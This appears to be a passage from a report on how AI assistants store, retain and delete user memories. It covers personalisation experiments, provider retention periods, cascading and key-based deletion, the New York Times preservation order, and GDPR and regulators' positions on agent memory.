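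*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) applies data minimisation to language models with an algorithm that searches for the version of a prompt that discloses the least while still producing a useful answer. It found that people could have far more protection than they usually get. The search has to compare the answers to different versions of a prompt, so it is better suited to benchmarking than to filtering live chats.

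In most experiments that vary the amount of history, the first few records provide most of the benefit. In *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), the score jumped when the model received one item of the user's history instead of none, and each further item added less. *PersonaFactor* (2026) shows the same rapid rise and levelling off. In *MoF* (2026), results were best with about 128 recent interactions on one task and improved little beyond a moderate number on another. In *APeB*, raising the number of records from 60 to 240 did not help.

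Ning and colleagues measured how stored history affects an agent's choices, using an invented user with a log of 3,051 events, such as restaurant bookings and payments. On choices that could be inferred from the log, the model Qwen3.8-27B was right 35% of the time with no history and 63% of the time with the 50 events most relevant to the task. Giving it the full log brought no further gain.

Extra history can make answers worse, because the model has to find the useful part among everything else. *LUCid* (2026) tested questions whose answers depended on something the user had mentioned in an earlier session. Qwen-3.5-27B answered 74.4% correctly when given only the relevant material, 60.3% with a history of five sessions, and 47.5% with 200 sessions, barely above the 46.1% it scored with no history. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) tested phone agents with user histories of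 very different sizes. In part of that test, four memory methods did no better than an agent without history, whatever the history's size.

Two studies, however, found that longer histories gave better results. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a method that learned which records to weigh did better with a user's full history than with the 10, 20, 30 or 50 records picked by a keyword search. The keyword search may have thrown out useful records, so the result may reflect poor selection as much as the value of a long history. *CoPA* (2026), a test of personalised question answering, also found the largest gains with the full history, but answers were slower.

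Most of these experiments vary how much the model reads, not how much the product stores. The 50 useful events in *iPrefBench* came from the full log, and a search can find them only if the tool kept them. If they were spread evenly and the tool had deleted all but the latest quarter of the log, about 12 would remain. The experiments support sending less history to the model, and so to its suppliers, more strongly than they support deleting it.

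Old records can keep about half their value or almost none, depending on what the person is writing. *WASP* (2026) measured how well a model predicted a person's writing, in collections of product reviews and of abstracts, after it read another piece of text. The same person's most recent text helped most. If we measure the benefit against reading a stranger's text, the person's oldest text helped 48% as much as the most recent in one collection and only 7% as much in the other.

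Recommender systems benefit more from older data. *ChronicleRec* (2026) hid each user's latest 1,000 actions from its model, and the model's score fell only from 0.558 to 0.550 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simpler model that saw just the recent actions scored 0.531. *Memento* (2026), on advertising at Meta, makes a commercial case for long retention because a short history misses seasonal shopping habits and changes in life stage. An improvement too small for any user to notice can be worth a lot to a company that shows billions of adverts, but the user bears the risk of the longer record.

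### When forgetting does harm

Averages can hide the loss of one important fact. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts an assistant that suggests recipes with one that sorts patients by urgency, where a missed allergy record could be life-threatening. Forgetting the reason for a decision can also do harm, as when a team no longer knows why it rejected a supplier and later hires it.

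Deleting stored memories can remove evidence needed to answer later questions. *MEMOIR* (Anand, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations with 1,905 questions about details from earlier sessions. It tried two ways of deleting the memories that seemed least useful, and a separate model classified 63.6% of deletions under one and 83.9% under the other as having destroyed needed evidence. Deleting by recency caused such losses in about 10% of cases, but that figure is based on at most 28 deletions.

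Merging similar memories was safer. When the software merged them without a check, 18 of 100 merges lost information. When at least two of three differently worded checks had to approve each merge, none of the 100 did. But the checked merges shrank the active store by only 1.4%, and the system archived the originals so that it could undo mistakes, so an intruder would find both the active store and the archive.

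One of Anand and colleagues' results shows why an average score is a poor guide to what is lost by storing less. A more aggressive mixture of merging and deletion cut the active store by 7.2%, and the overall retrieval score rose slightly, from 58.8% to 59.5%. But the system could no longer answer 65 of the 1,120 questions it had been able to answer before. If one of those questions had been about penicillin, the loss could have harmed the user despite the higher average.

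Benchmarks of this kind favour keeping everything, though, because their questions reward recall of old details and their scores ignore the harm a leak would do. Real users rarely ask what they said in the third of 32 conversations. *iPrefBench* is closer to ordinary use. In its tests, the user's old habits sometimes misled the agents, which did worse than usual on the ten tasks where recent behaviour differed from an earlier pattern.

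An assistant with less memory can ask the user for the details it lacks. When Ning and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 5 look for gaps and ask about them before starting, its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, and it consulted the user 1.37 times per task instead of 0.24. Over half of the questions were unnecessary, which would soon annoy people. Without this step, agents tended to guess, and none of the seven models asked for even half of the details that only the user could supply. Cutting an assistant's memory without making it ask more often would therefore replace a privacy risk with a risk of confident mistakes.

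*Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which an agent loses its user's trust if it forgets important preferences and endangers the user's privacy if it never forgets. According to Lin and colleagues, its simulations showed no significant difference in privacy between several forgetting rules, although the rules differed in usefulness and cost. Deciding what to save may matter more than choosing a rule for what to drop.

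### Which memories earn their risk

A memory is worth keeping if its yearly benefit exceeds its expected loss:

*u* × *c* > *p* × *h*

A memory is worth storing if its value over a year exceeds the expected loss from a breach. Its value is the number of times the assistant would use it multiplied by the average cost of not having it each time, and the expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by the harm from leaking that memory. These examples assume a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach and use invented values for the rest. A nut allergy might matter for 100 meals a year, with an average cost of $0.50 per meal if the assistant doesn't know about it, including the occasional dangerous mistake. Storing it is then worth $50 a year, against an expected loss of $0.50 if a leak would do $100 of harm. A past psychiatric illness might come up once a year, and storing it would save a few seconds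 of retyping, worth $0.10. If exposure would do $5,000 of harm, the expected loss is $25.

A short list of lasting facts and decisions is clearly worth storing. Allergies, diet, accessibility needs and the reasons for past choices take up a few lines, come up often and are hard to replace if the assistant fails to ask about them. The user should see and confirm them, because a wrong allergy record is dangerous too.

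Recent history is also worth keeping, since the newest records help most and an assistant needs them to pick up unfinished work. The case for keeping old raw logs is much weaker. Extracted preferences worked about as well as raw logs in *APeB*, and old text in *WASP* gave at most half the benefit of recent text and sometimes almost none. People who like to search their old chats have a good reason to keep them, but they could still do so with an archive encrypted with keys that only they hold, like the one in Proton's Lumo.

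Storing passwords and access keys is not worth the risk, because a password manager does the job better. Storing sensitive facts that matter only once or twice a year is usually not worth it either, because the assistant can ask for them when it needs them.

Continuous records of clicks, typing and screen contents have the least evidence that they make an assistant more useful. The gains in *iPrefBench* came from structured events such as bookings and purchases, which apps already store compactly. None of these experiments tested whether logging everything on the screen makes an assistant better than logging only such events. A tool that captures the screen therefore keeps the largest and most revealing store of user data for a benefit that nobody has measured.

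## Retention limits and deletion

In late 2026, the main AI providers' retention periods range from 72 hours for temporary chats with Google's Gemini to seven years for the safety scores Anthropic gives some conversations with Claude. A retention period limits what a breach exposes only if it covers every copy of the data, and most of these periods cover only some copies.

### What the main providers promise

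The table gives retention periods for personal accounts. It draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's help pages for Copilot.

| Data | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 18 months by default in the older app; no fixed period given for the new app of August 2026 |
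| Deleted chats | Erased within 30 days | Erased within 30 days | No number of days given | No number of days given |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours | No period given for personal accounts |
| Memories | Until the user deletes them | No separate period given | Drawn from saved chats; deleting a chat stops its use | Until the user deletes them |
| Chats used for training | No period given; opting out covers new chats only | Up to 5 years without the user's identity, if the user allows training | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read | The new app does not train foundation models on chats |

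The defaults matter because many people never open the settings. With the default settings, someone who has sent 40 messages a day for three years has 43,800 messages stored in ChatGPT but only about 21,900 in Gemini, where the older half has been deleted.

The exceptions to these periods can be long. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a chat as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the systems' scores for seven. It keeps feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and the attached chat for five years. OpenAI exempts chats that it has already separated from the user's account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep data for longer when the law or an investigation requires it.

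Google's human reviewers read a subset of chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years even if the user deletes them. It first separates them from the user's account. This partly protects the user's identity, but the text may still show who wrote it, and Google can no longer find a chat when the user wants it deleted.

Switching memory off does not always delete what the product has saved. ChatGPT and the new Copilot app keep saved memories. The workplace version of Copilot deletes its inferences after 30 days, unless the user switches the feature back on before then.

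### How one fact outlives its deletion

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant that her new door code is 74200. Suppose she does so on 1 March, and the provider follows periods like OpenAI's. Alice deletes the chat on 1 April, and this happens to each copy:

- The provider erases the chat itself by 1 May.
- The saved memory "Alice's door code is 74200" stays, because OpenAI stores it separately from the chat. Alice finds the memory and deletes it on 1 June.
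- A log of the deleted memory may remain for another 30 days, until 1 July.
- A summary of Alice's week also mentions the code. Unless the software recorded which chats the summary came from, nobody knows that it needs changing.
- The embedding of her message, though marked as deleted, stays in the search index until the operator rebuilds it.
- Each night's backup contains whatever existed that night. If the provider keeps backups for 30 days, the one from 30 June preserves the log until 30 July.

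The code therefore remains stored for about four months after Alice thinks she has deleted it, and longer in the summary. If she had also uploaded the landlord's letter, ChatGPT might have saved the file to her library, and deleting the chat would not remove it from there.

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long test conversations and had a small open model write memories from them. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one memory. The researchers then deleted the original messages in the ordinary way and gave a simulated attacker every remaining file. The attacker recovered something about 70 of the 71 secrets, some from memories and others from database space that the software had marked as free but not overwritten. The researchers also found that when a user deletes a memory in mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, the software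 writes the old text into a history table.

### Expiry rules

*Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, security guidance from the American research institute RAND, advises operators to disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once they no longer need it. This is meant to stop an AI system from reusing dangerous queries, revealing private data, or acting on tool results from earlier sessions. RAND describes the goal as making old memory inaccessible for retrieval, which does not stop an intruder from copying the database. Encryption protects against such a breach only if the intruder can't reach the key. RAND does not specify a retention period in days, so each operator has to decide when it no longer needs a memory.

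The simplest rule is a fixed expiry date, such as Gemini's 18 months. Users can understand it, and nobody has to judge what each item is worth. It fails when it covers one kind of record but not others made from it. An employer can set a rule that deletes staff chats with Microsoft 365 Copilot after three months, but the rule does not delete the memories drawn from those chats. According to Microsoft, those are stored in a hidden folder of each employee's mailbox, and administrators have no setting that makes them expire. Even when memories do expire, the expiry period can restart. If a tool keeps each summary for 30 days and uses each month's summary to write the next, a user's door code could remain in the summaries for years. A summary should expire on the same day as the oldest item it came from.

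Some systems let memories fade with disuse. A common version, modelled on research into human forgetting, gives each memory a strength

*R* = e^(−*t*/*S*)

where *t* is the number of days since the assistant last used it and *S* is a number that grows with each use. With *S* = 10, a memory falls to 5% strength after 30 unused days. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, points out that most such systems only lower the memory's rank in searches. The text is still there, and the right question can still bring it up. The rule also favours the wrong things. A penicillin allergy that comes up once in five years fades, while a divorce that the user mentions every week never does. In their survey of memory security, Lin and colleagues add that an attacker's planted entry may stay alive because the assistant keeps using it, while legitimate entries disappear.

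A third approach sets shorter periods for sensitive data. Suppose a tool keeps ordinary items for a year and health items for 30 days, and its classifier fails to recognise one health item in five. The average health item then stays for

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 365 = 97 days

which is more than three times the intended period. It would be safer to give everything the short period and extend it only for kinds of data that the software recognises as harmless, since an unrecognised diagnosis would then expire early. Current practice partly runs the other way. A chat that Anthropic's safety systems flag may be among the most embarrassing a person has ever written, yet the company may keep its text for up to two years, whereas it erases an ordinary chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

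### Cascading deletion

Cascading deletion, which removes a record and everything made from it, relies on lineage and works in three steps:

1. Each time the model writes a memory, the software saves a list of the items it used.
2. When the user deletes a message, the software follows these lists to every memory made from it, including memories made from other memories.
3. It deletes those memories. If one also drew on items that survive, the model writes it again from the survivors.

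*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compared deleting only the original record with also using recorded sources to find and delete the summaries made from it. When only the original was deleted, a model could still recover the fact from earlier summaries. When the summaries were deleted too, no facts were recovered. However, the summaries in this test were extracted by a fixed rule, and the records of their sources were complete. The result therefore provides little evidence about memories that a language model has reworded, or about products with incomplete records.

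The assistant may also have used the fact in a task that is still running. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the saved record had no effect because the fact remained in the agent's earlier answer, running summary, plan and cache. The researchers removed it by returning the agent to the point before the fact arrived and replaying only the steps that had depended on it. This left no trace of the fact in their tests and required the model to reprocess 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a complete restart.

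Deleted facts can also survive in things the user said on other occasions. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in three memory systems. After each kind of deletion, the researchers gave a model the remaining items related to a fact and checked whether it could still infer the fact.

| What the researchers deleted | Facts the model could still work out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94–100% |
| The messages in which the user stated the fact, and items made from them | 85–99% |
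| The best matches from a search for the fact | 48–86% |
| Items that a model picked from 20 search results | 39–76% |

One of the three systems stored only the original messages, not summaries, yet 59% to 62% of its facts survived the search-based deletion. The remaining evidence was therefore in other messages. For example, someone who deletes "I have diabetes" may leave behind a question about storing insulin on a flight. The software cannot find that question by tracing lineage, because neither message was derived from the other.

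The model in this test received exactly the items the researchers had labelled as evidence, while an intruder would first have to find them. The results still suggest that asking the assistant about a fact is an unreliable way to check that it has been deleted. After the first kind of deletion, the assistant's own success at answering fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, so a user who asked about the fact might have concluded that it was gone.

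### Destroying the keys

Overwriting every copy in every backup is slow and easy to get wrong. The alternative is to encrypt the data from the start and destroy the key when the data is due for deletion. This makes all the copies unreadable at once, including forgotten ones.

*Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that searches made 672.7 comparisons per query both before and after the database had marked records as deleted, as one would expect if those records were still in the index. Turning a deleted embedding back into text took about 31 milliseconds at close to the best quality the attack could reach. The paper proposes encrypting each user's embeddings with a separate key. On every deletion request, the system moves the user to a new key, discards the old one and issues a signed proof that it has done so. The keys have to be kept in a separate system from the embeddings, since an intruder who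 takes both can read everything.

A separate key for each message or period does not reach the copies that a model has written elsewhere. When Ameur and colleagues tried it on their 71 planted secrets, the simulated attacker still recovered something about 67. Their own system, LinEra, makes the key of each memory depend on the keys of everything it came from:

*k* = H(*k*₁, *k*₂, …, *k*ₘ, *s*)

Here *k*₁ to *k*ₘ are the keys of all the items the model had in front of it when it wrote the memory, *s* is a secret number belonging to that memory alone, and H is a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards. When Alice asks the assistant to forget her message, the system does the following:

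1. It starts with a master key, from which it can compute the key of any message.
2. It replaces the master key with a version that can compute every message key except the one for Alice's message. This adds at most 1.3 kilobytes to the stored master key.
3. It can no longer compute the keys of the summary, the fact or the profile entry either, because each depends on the missing one. It does not need to know where the copies are.

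With this system, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets, even with every file and the current master key. That protection holds only if the old master key has also been destroyed. If a provider backs up its keys every night, the provider or a thief could restore the previous day's key from the backup.

Deleting one message also destroys every memory the model wrote while that message was in its prompt, whether or not the memory mentions it. If a user deletes a share *p* of all messages, and each memory draws on *f* messages, the share of memories lost is about

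1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

Deleting 1% of messages removes 3.9% of memories when each memory draws on four messages, and 63% when each draws on 100. In one experiment, a model that summarised whole sessions and reread its earlier summaries drew on an average of 181.5 messages per memory. Deleting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of its memories, compared with 3.8% for a model that took notes on four messages at a time.

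Ameur and colleagues also asked questions whose evidence had survived the deletion and scored the answers from 0 to 100. The score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session memories and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message notes. When the model rewrote the lost memories from the surviving messages, the whole-session score returned to 27.9. Short notes therefore look better on both counts, but the model copied secrets word for word into them more often (68 of 71), so it is more important that deletion reaches them.

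The researchers tried to keep more memories by counting only the three most similar items as a memory's sources. With whole-session memories, the attacker then learned the subject of 13 secrets. Even the full version cannot help if Alice mentioned her code in a second message that she forgot to delete, or if somebody copied the text before she asked for its deletion.

### Checking that the data is gone

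*MemCut* shows that asking an assistant about a deleted fact can be a misleading test of whether the fact is gone. Jarin and colleagues used this test and still found deleted facts in ChatGPT's answers two days later. Lin and colleagues describe stronger evidence in their survey of personal agents. The provider can inspect the memories made from the deleted item, and it can test the assistant again after restoring an old version or saving new memories, either of which may bring the fact back. A provider that restores a backup therefore has to repeat every deletion made since the backup was taken. This requires a list of deleted items, which should hold only their identification numbers.

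Lin and colleagues' memory security survey offers a standard that an auditor could apply. For a set of deleted facts, the chance that a test question exposes one must satisfy

P(exposure) ≤ ε

Before testing, the auditor sets the limit ε, the questions and the parts of the system to test, and confirms that the facts were available before deletion. A strict limit requires many tests. If the true chance of exposure were 1%, an auditor would still see 300 clean answers in a row about 5% of the time, so supporting a limit of 1% takes roughly 300 clean, independent tests. Those tests cover only the questions the auditor thought of. A signed deletion proof like the one in *Ghost Vectors* has a similar weakness, since the signature identifies who vouches for the deletion but does not prove that no other copy of the key exists.

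None of these methods removes information that a model has absorbed in training. A model's weights, its parameters, contain no separate record with a date and an owner that could be deleted when a retention period ends. Anthropic states that a chat the user deletes will not train future models, but that it stays in models already trained and in training runs under way. According to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, opting out of training in ChatGPT covers only new conversations. Microsoft says that models learn general patterns rather than memorising conversations, and it removes names, phone numbers and similar details before training. Models do memorise some text, though. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce real people's contact details. Researchers are developing machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove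 the influence of particular data, but keeping the data out of training is far more certain.

### The New York Times preservation order

A court can order a company to keep data beyond its usual retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without paying for them. The Times and other news publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers kept as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

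This was a legal hold, a duty to preserve data that would otherwise be deleted, and it overrode users' choices to delete their chats. OpenAI objected on 3 June in its filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and arguing that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it. Two days later, OpenAI explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own products. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, which the judge had excluded at a hearing on 27 May, or the version for universities. Business customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their prompts.

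Many users learned of the court order only in June, about three weeks after it took effect. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since mid-May, and that one user's angry post about it drew more than a million views. The software engineer Simon Willison suggested that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not override.

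OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately, where only a small legal and security team could open them. That lowers the chance of a breach, but the hold made the store much larger. If a user sent 40 messages a day and deleted each one at once, OpenAI would normally have held 1,200 of these deleted messages because of its 30-day delay before erasure. By 26 September, after 136 days under the order, that total would have grown to 6,640.

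The parties then agreed to end the arrangement, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from preserving new data as of 26 September. It left these duties in place:

- OpenAI must keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
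- It must go on preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the users are. Most of the domains belong to news or content sites.
- Both sides remain bound by the federal rule that lets a court penalise a party for losing electronic evidence it should have kept.

In an update on 22 October, OpenAI described the remaining store as limited user data from April to September 2025. The April date fits the 30-day delay, since a chat deleted in mid-April was still waiting for erasure when the order arrived. OpenAI said it was not giving this data to the newspaper or the court "at this time".

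In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI still had them because of its normal retention practice, so a shorter standard retention period would have protected more of them than any change to the preservation order.

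### Whether providers need to keep so much

Providers have good reasons to keep some data, the most pressing being to detect abuse, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns also show up as patterns rather than in single prompts. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has therefore kept all prompts and answers for its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had Zero Data Retention. Staff can read them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that reviewers cannot alter.

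This supports keeping everything for weeks, but not for years. Google keeps temporary chats for only 72 hours, although it too uses them to protect its users and the public. A provider could delete unflagged chats after 30 days and keep flagged ones for two years. If its systems flagged one chat in 1,000, it would hold on average about 31 days' worth of text, compared with 730 if it kept everything for two years. It would miss some campaigns that unfold slowly, and people whose chats it flagged by mistake would bear most of the remaining risk. Keeping only the scores after the first few months would reduce that risk and still let the provider identify repeat offenders, though a score for self-harm or extremism is sensitive too.

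Audit is another reason to keep old data, because a company that finds a planted memory needs to know what it contained and when it appeared. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced plans to let administrators keep old versions of Copilot's memories for security investigations. These would help after an attack, but they could also preserve what an employee had corrected or deleted. Mandiant reported that the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days, so keeping old versions for longer than six months would add little for most investigations. Temporary chats on work accounts raise the same problem, because Microsoft lets the employer's retention policy apply to them after they disappear from the employee's view.

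Users also want their history, and an 18-month limit would delete a conversation that someone had meant to reread. A provider could let users mark the chats they want to keep and expire the rest, or move old chats to a user-encrypted archive like the one in Proton's Lumo. Either would be better for users who value their history than keeping everything for everyone. The default matters most for people who stop using a service. Gemini's default deletes an abandoned account's ordinary chats 18 months after the last message, whereas ChatGPT keeps them until somebody deletes them, which a person who has forgotten the account is unlikely to do.

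## What data-protection law requires

The GDPR requires each company to justify how long it keeps personal data, but sets no fixed periods. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU, and the United Kingdom has kept a nearly identical law. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor, such as a cloud host, handles the data on the controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

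### The rules and their pending amendment

| Rule | Article | What the controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | 5(1)(b) | Collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes |
| Data minimisation | 5(1)(c) | Use only data that those purposes need |
| Storage limitation | 5(1)(e) | Keep data that can identify someone no longer than those purposes need |
| Erasure | 17 | Delete a person's data on request in certain cases, such as when the purpose no longer needs them |
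| Protection by design and by default | 25 | Build these principles into the system, and use only necessary data unless the person chooses otherwise |
| Security | 32 | Protect data in proportion to the risk |
| Notice to the regulator | 33 | Report a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
| Notice to the people affected | 34 | Tell them without undue delay if the risk to them is high |

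Article 25 of the GDPR expressly covers how long a company stores data, so a company that keeps everything by default cannot comply just by offering a setting that shortens the period. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised changes to personal data as well as theft, so a planted memory may count as a breach even if the attacker never reads anything.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Companies would have to tell regulators only about breaches likely to cause a high risk, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package*, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to a European Parliament summary. The proposal would also change when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, count as personal. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that in February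 2026 the EU's data-protection bodies supported the new breach rules but opposed any change to the definition of personal data.

None of this was law by late October 2026. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The governments still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which at one point paused its own talks because its largest party group was split, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

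Under the higher threshold, a company would probably still have to report the theft of someone's full chat history, but it might not have to report a leak of a few days of logs without names. A regulator that hears of fewer breaches would also have fewer occasions to check how much data a company keeps.

### Better personalisation as a purpose

Suppose an assistant saves every chat, writes memories from all of them and keeps both until the user deletes them. It does this by default, and the company's stated purpose is "better personalisation".

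"Improving users' experience" is probably too vague a purpose for storing user context. In 2013 the group of European regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board gave it as an example of a purpose that is usually not specific enough without more detail. The group was interpreting an older law, but the GDPR kept the same wording about purposes.

*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on AI agents by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, also warns that organisations may define their purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. The regulator says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", and an assistant that remembers everything comes close to having that kind of access.

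The EU's Court of Justice came closest to ruling on unlimited memory in October 2024, in a case that privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. It held that data minimisation prohibits a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type of data". The court was applying the general minimisation principle, which also covers AI assistants, though an AI company could argue that its users want the memory, whereas few people ask for targeted advertising.

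The company's best defence is that a general assistant has to be ready for any request. Some organisations the ICO consulted argued that agents learn and perform better with more context, while many others wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may see. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that it is harder to determine what is "necessary" when the agent's task is open-ended.

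The experiments on personalisation weaken that defence, because in most of them a small part of the user's history gave most of the benefit. A company that claims to need the full record would have to explain what the rest adds. It could meet the rule more easily by splitting its purpose into specific ones and keeping only the data each requires. For example, suggesting suitable recipes requires one line about the user's diet for as long as the diet lasts, and resuming an unfinished project requires that project's chats until it ends.

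### Whether derived memories are personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A memory such as "has epilepsy", saved under someone's account, qualifies even if a model wrote it. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper were the candidate's personal data, so the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. A false memory is also personal data, and the user can demand a correction. The ICO notes that an error in an agent's memory could affect many later decisions.

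A memory about health also falls under Article 9, which forbids using such data unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the most likely exception is explicit consent. The ICO says agents may struggle to obtain this consent unless people have a genuine choice, for example if the service works properly without the sensitive data and users can opt for more personalisation. A user who mentions epilepsy to ask about driving has not explicitly agreed to a permanent record of it, so memory that is on by default is hardest to justify legally for the data that could do the most harm.

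It is less clear whether embeddings and pseudonymised records count as personal data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB that this can depend on who holds them. The question is whether the recipient could identify the person by "the means reasonably likely to be used" (White & Case, 2026). An AI provider that keeps embeddings next to its users' email addresses clearly can, but a supplier that receives only the embeddings, with no account names, might argue that it cannot.

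That argument gets weaker as embedding inversion and automated identification improve. The GDPR's preamble lists cost, time and available technology as factors in deciding which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. Data that were anonymous for a small supplier in 2020 may therefore not be anonymous now. In the guidance described here, no regulator has applied the test to stored embeddings.

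### What regulators have asked of agent memory

Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, has given the fullest answer. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) runs to 71 pages and advises organisations that use AI agents to handle personal data. It states that memory should hold the minimum that the agent needs to operate, and warns against "default memory" of unnecessary data. It recommends several measures:

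- Separate the memory by task, by case and by user where necessary, so that a password someone supplied for one purpose cannot turn up in another.
- Set strict retention periods for each category of data and each component of the system.
- Let the user switch persistent memory off, or leave it off by default, for whole tasks or only for risky steps. The AEPD points out that this differs from telling the model to ignore what it has saved.
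- Clean the memory automatically by expiring old or unused entries and removing stored passwords.
- Have shared components, such as an outside language model, log where a request came from and its type, but not its content.

The AEPD also expects organisations to design memory so that both customers and the agent's users can see, correct and erase what it holds about them. If a customer-service agent saves past complaints to handle new ones better, the organisation has to ask whether it needs the earlier customers' personal details at all.

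The AEPD's guidance leaves a large gap because it excludes the use of agents in the home. It applies more directly to an assistant that a bank gives its staff than to one that a person uses to discuss a divorce. The UK ICO's report covers personal assistants and lists the concentration of personal information in them among the new risks. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* adds that such concentrations may attract attackers, but notes that the report is not formal guidance. The European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion on AI models deals mainly with training data and whether a trained model is anonymous. It does not settle how long an assistant may keep memories.

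### Memory on the user's own machine

The GDPR does not apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home to manage their own messages therefore has no duties under it, even though its files describe friends and colleagues. At work, the employer is the controller. The AEPD considers that an organisation running an agent entirely on its own equipment does not need to work out who else is responsible, because no outside company is involved, but adds that most agents use outside services.

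The law is harder to apply to the software's maker. OpenAI has duties while it summarises the events from Computer History. Once the summaries are on the user's Mac, it could argue that it holds nothing and that the user is the controller. The opposing argument is that a controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and OpenAI chose what the files contain, their format and the folder. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it had no access to them. None of the regulators described here has decided whether the same reasoning covers an AI company and the files its app leaves on a laptop.

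The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may partly close the gap. Most of it applies from December 2027, and it will require makers of commercial software to protect stored data, for example by encryption, and to limit the data their products process. These duties apply whether or not the maker controls the data. The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which may exclude some of the agents that keep their memory in plain files.

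### The fines against Free Mobile and Free

France has punished over-long retention together with a breach. In October 2024 an attacker broke into the systems of the telecoms companies Free Mobile and Free and accessed data on 24 million subscriber contracts, including some customers' bank account numbers. More than 2,500 people complained, and the French regulator, the CNIL, inspected both companies. In January 2026 it fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million (CNIL, *Data breach*, 2026).

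The CNIL found two failings at both companies. First, the login procedure for staff using the internal network was not strong enough, and the tools for spotting unusual behaviour did not work. The regulator acknowledged that nobody can eliminate every risk, but reasoned that secure logins and working detection tools make a breach less likely, and less severe if it happens. Second, the email to customers left out information that Article 34 requires, so they could not tell directly from it what the breach meant for them or how to protect themselves.

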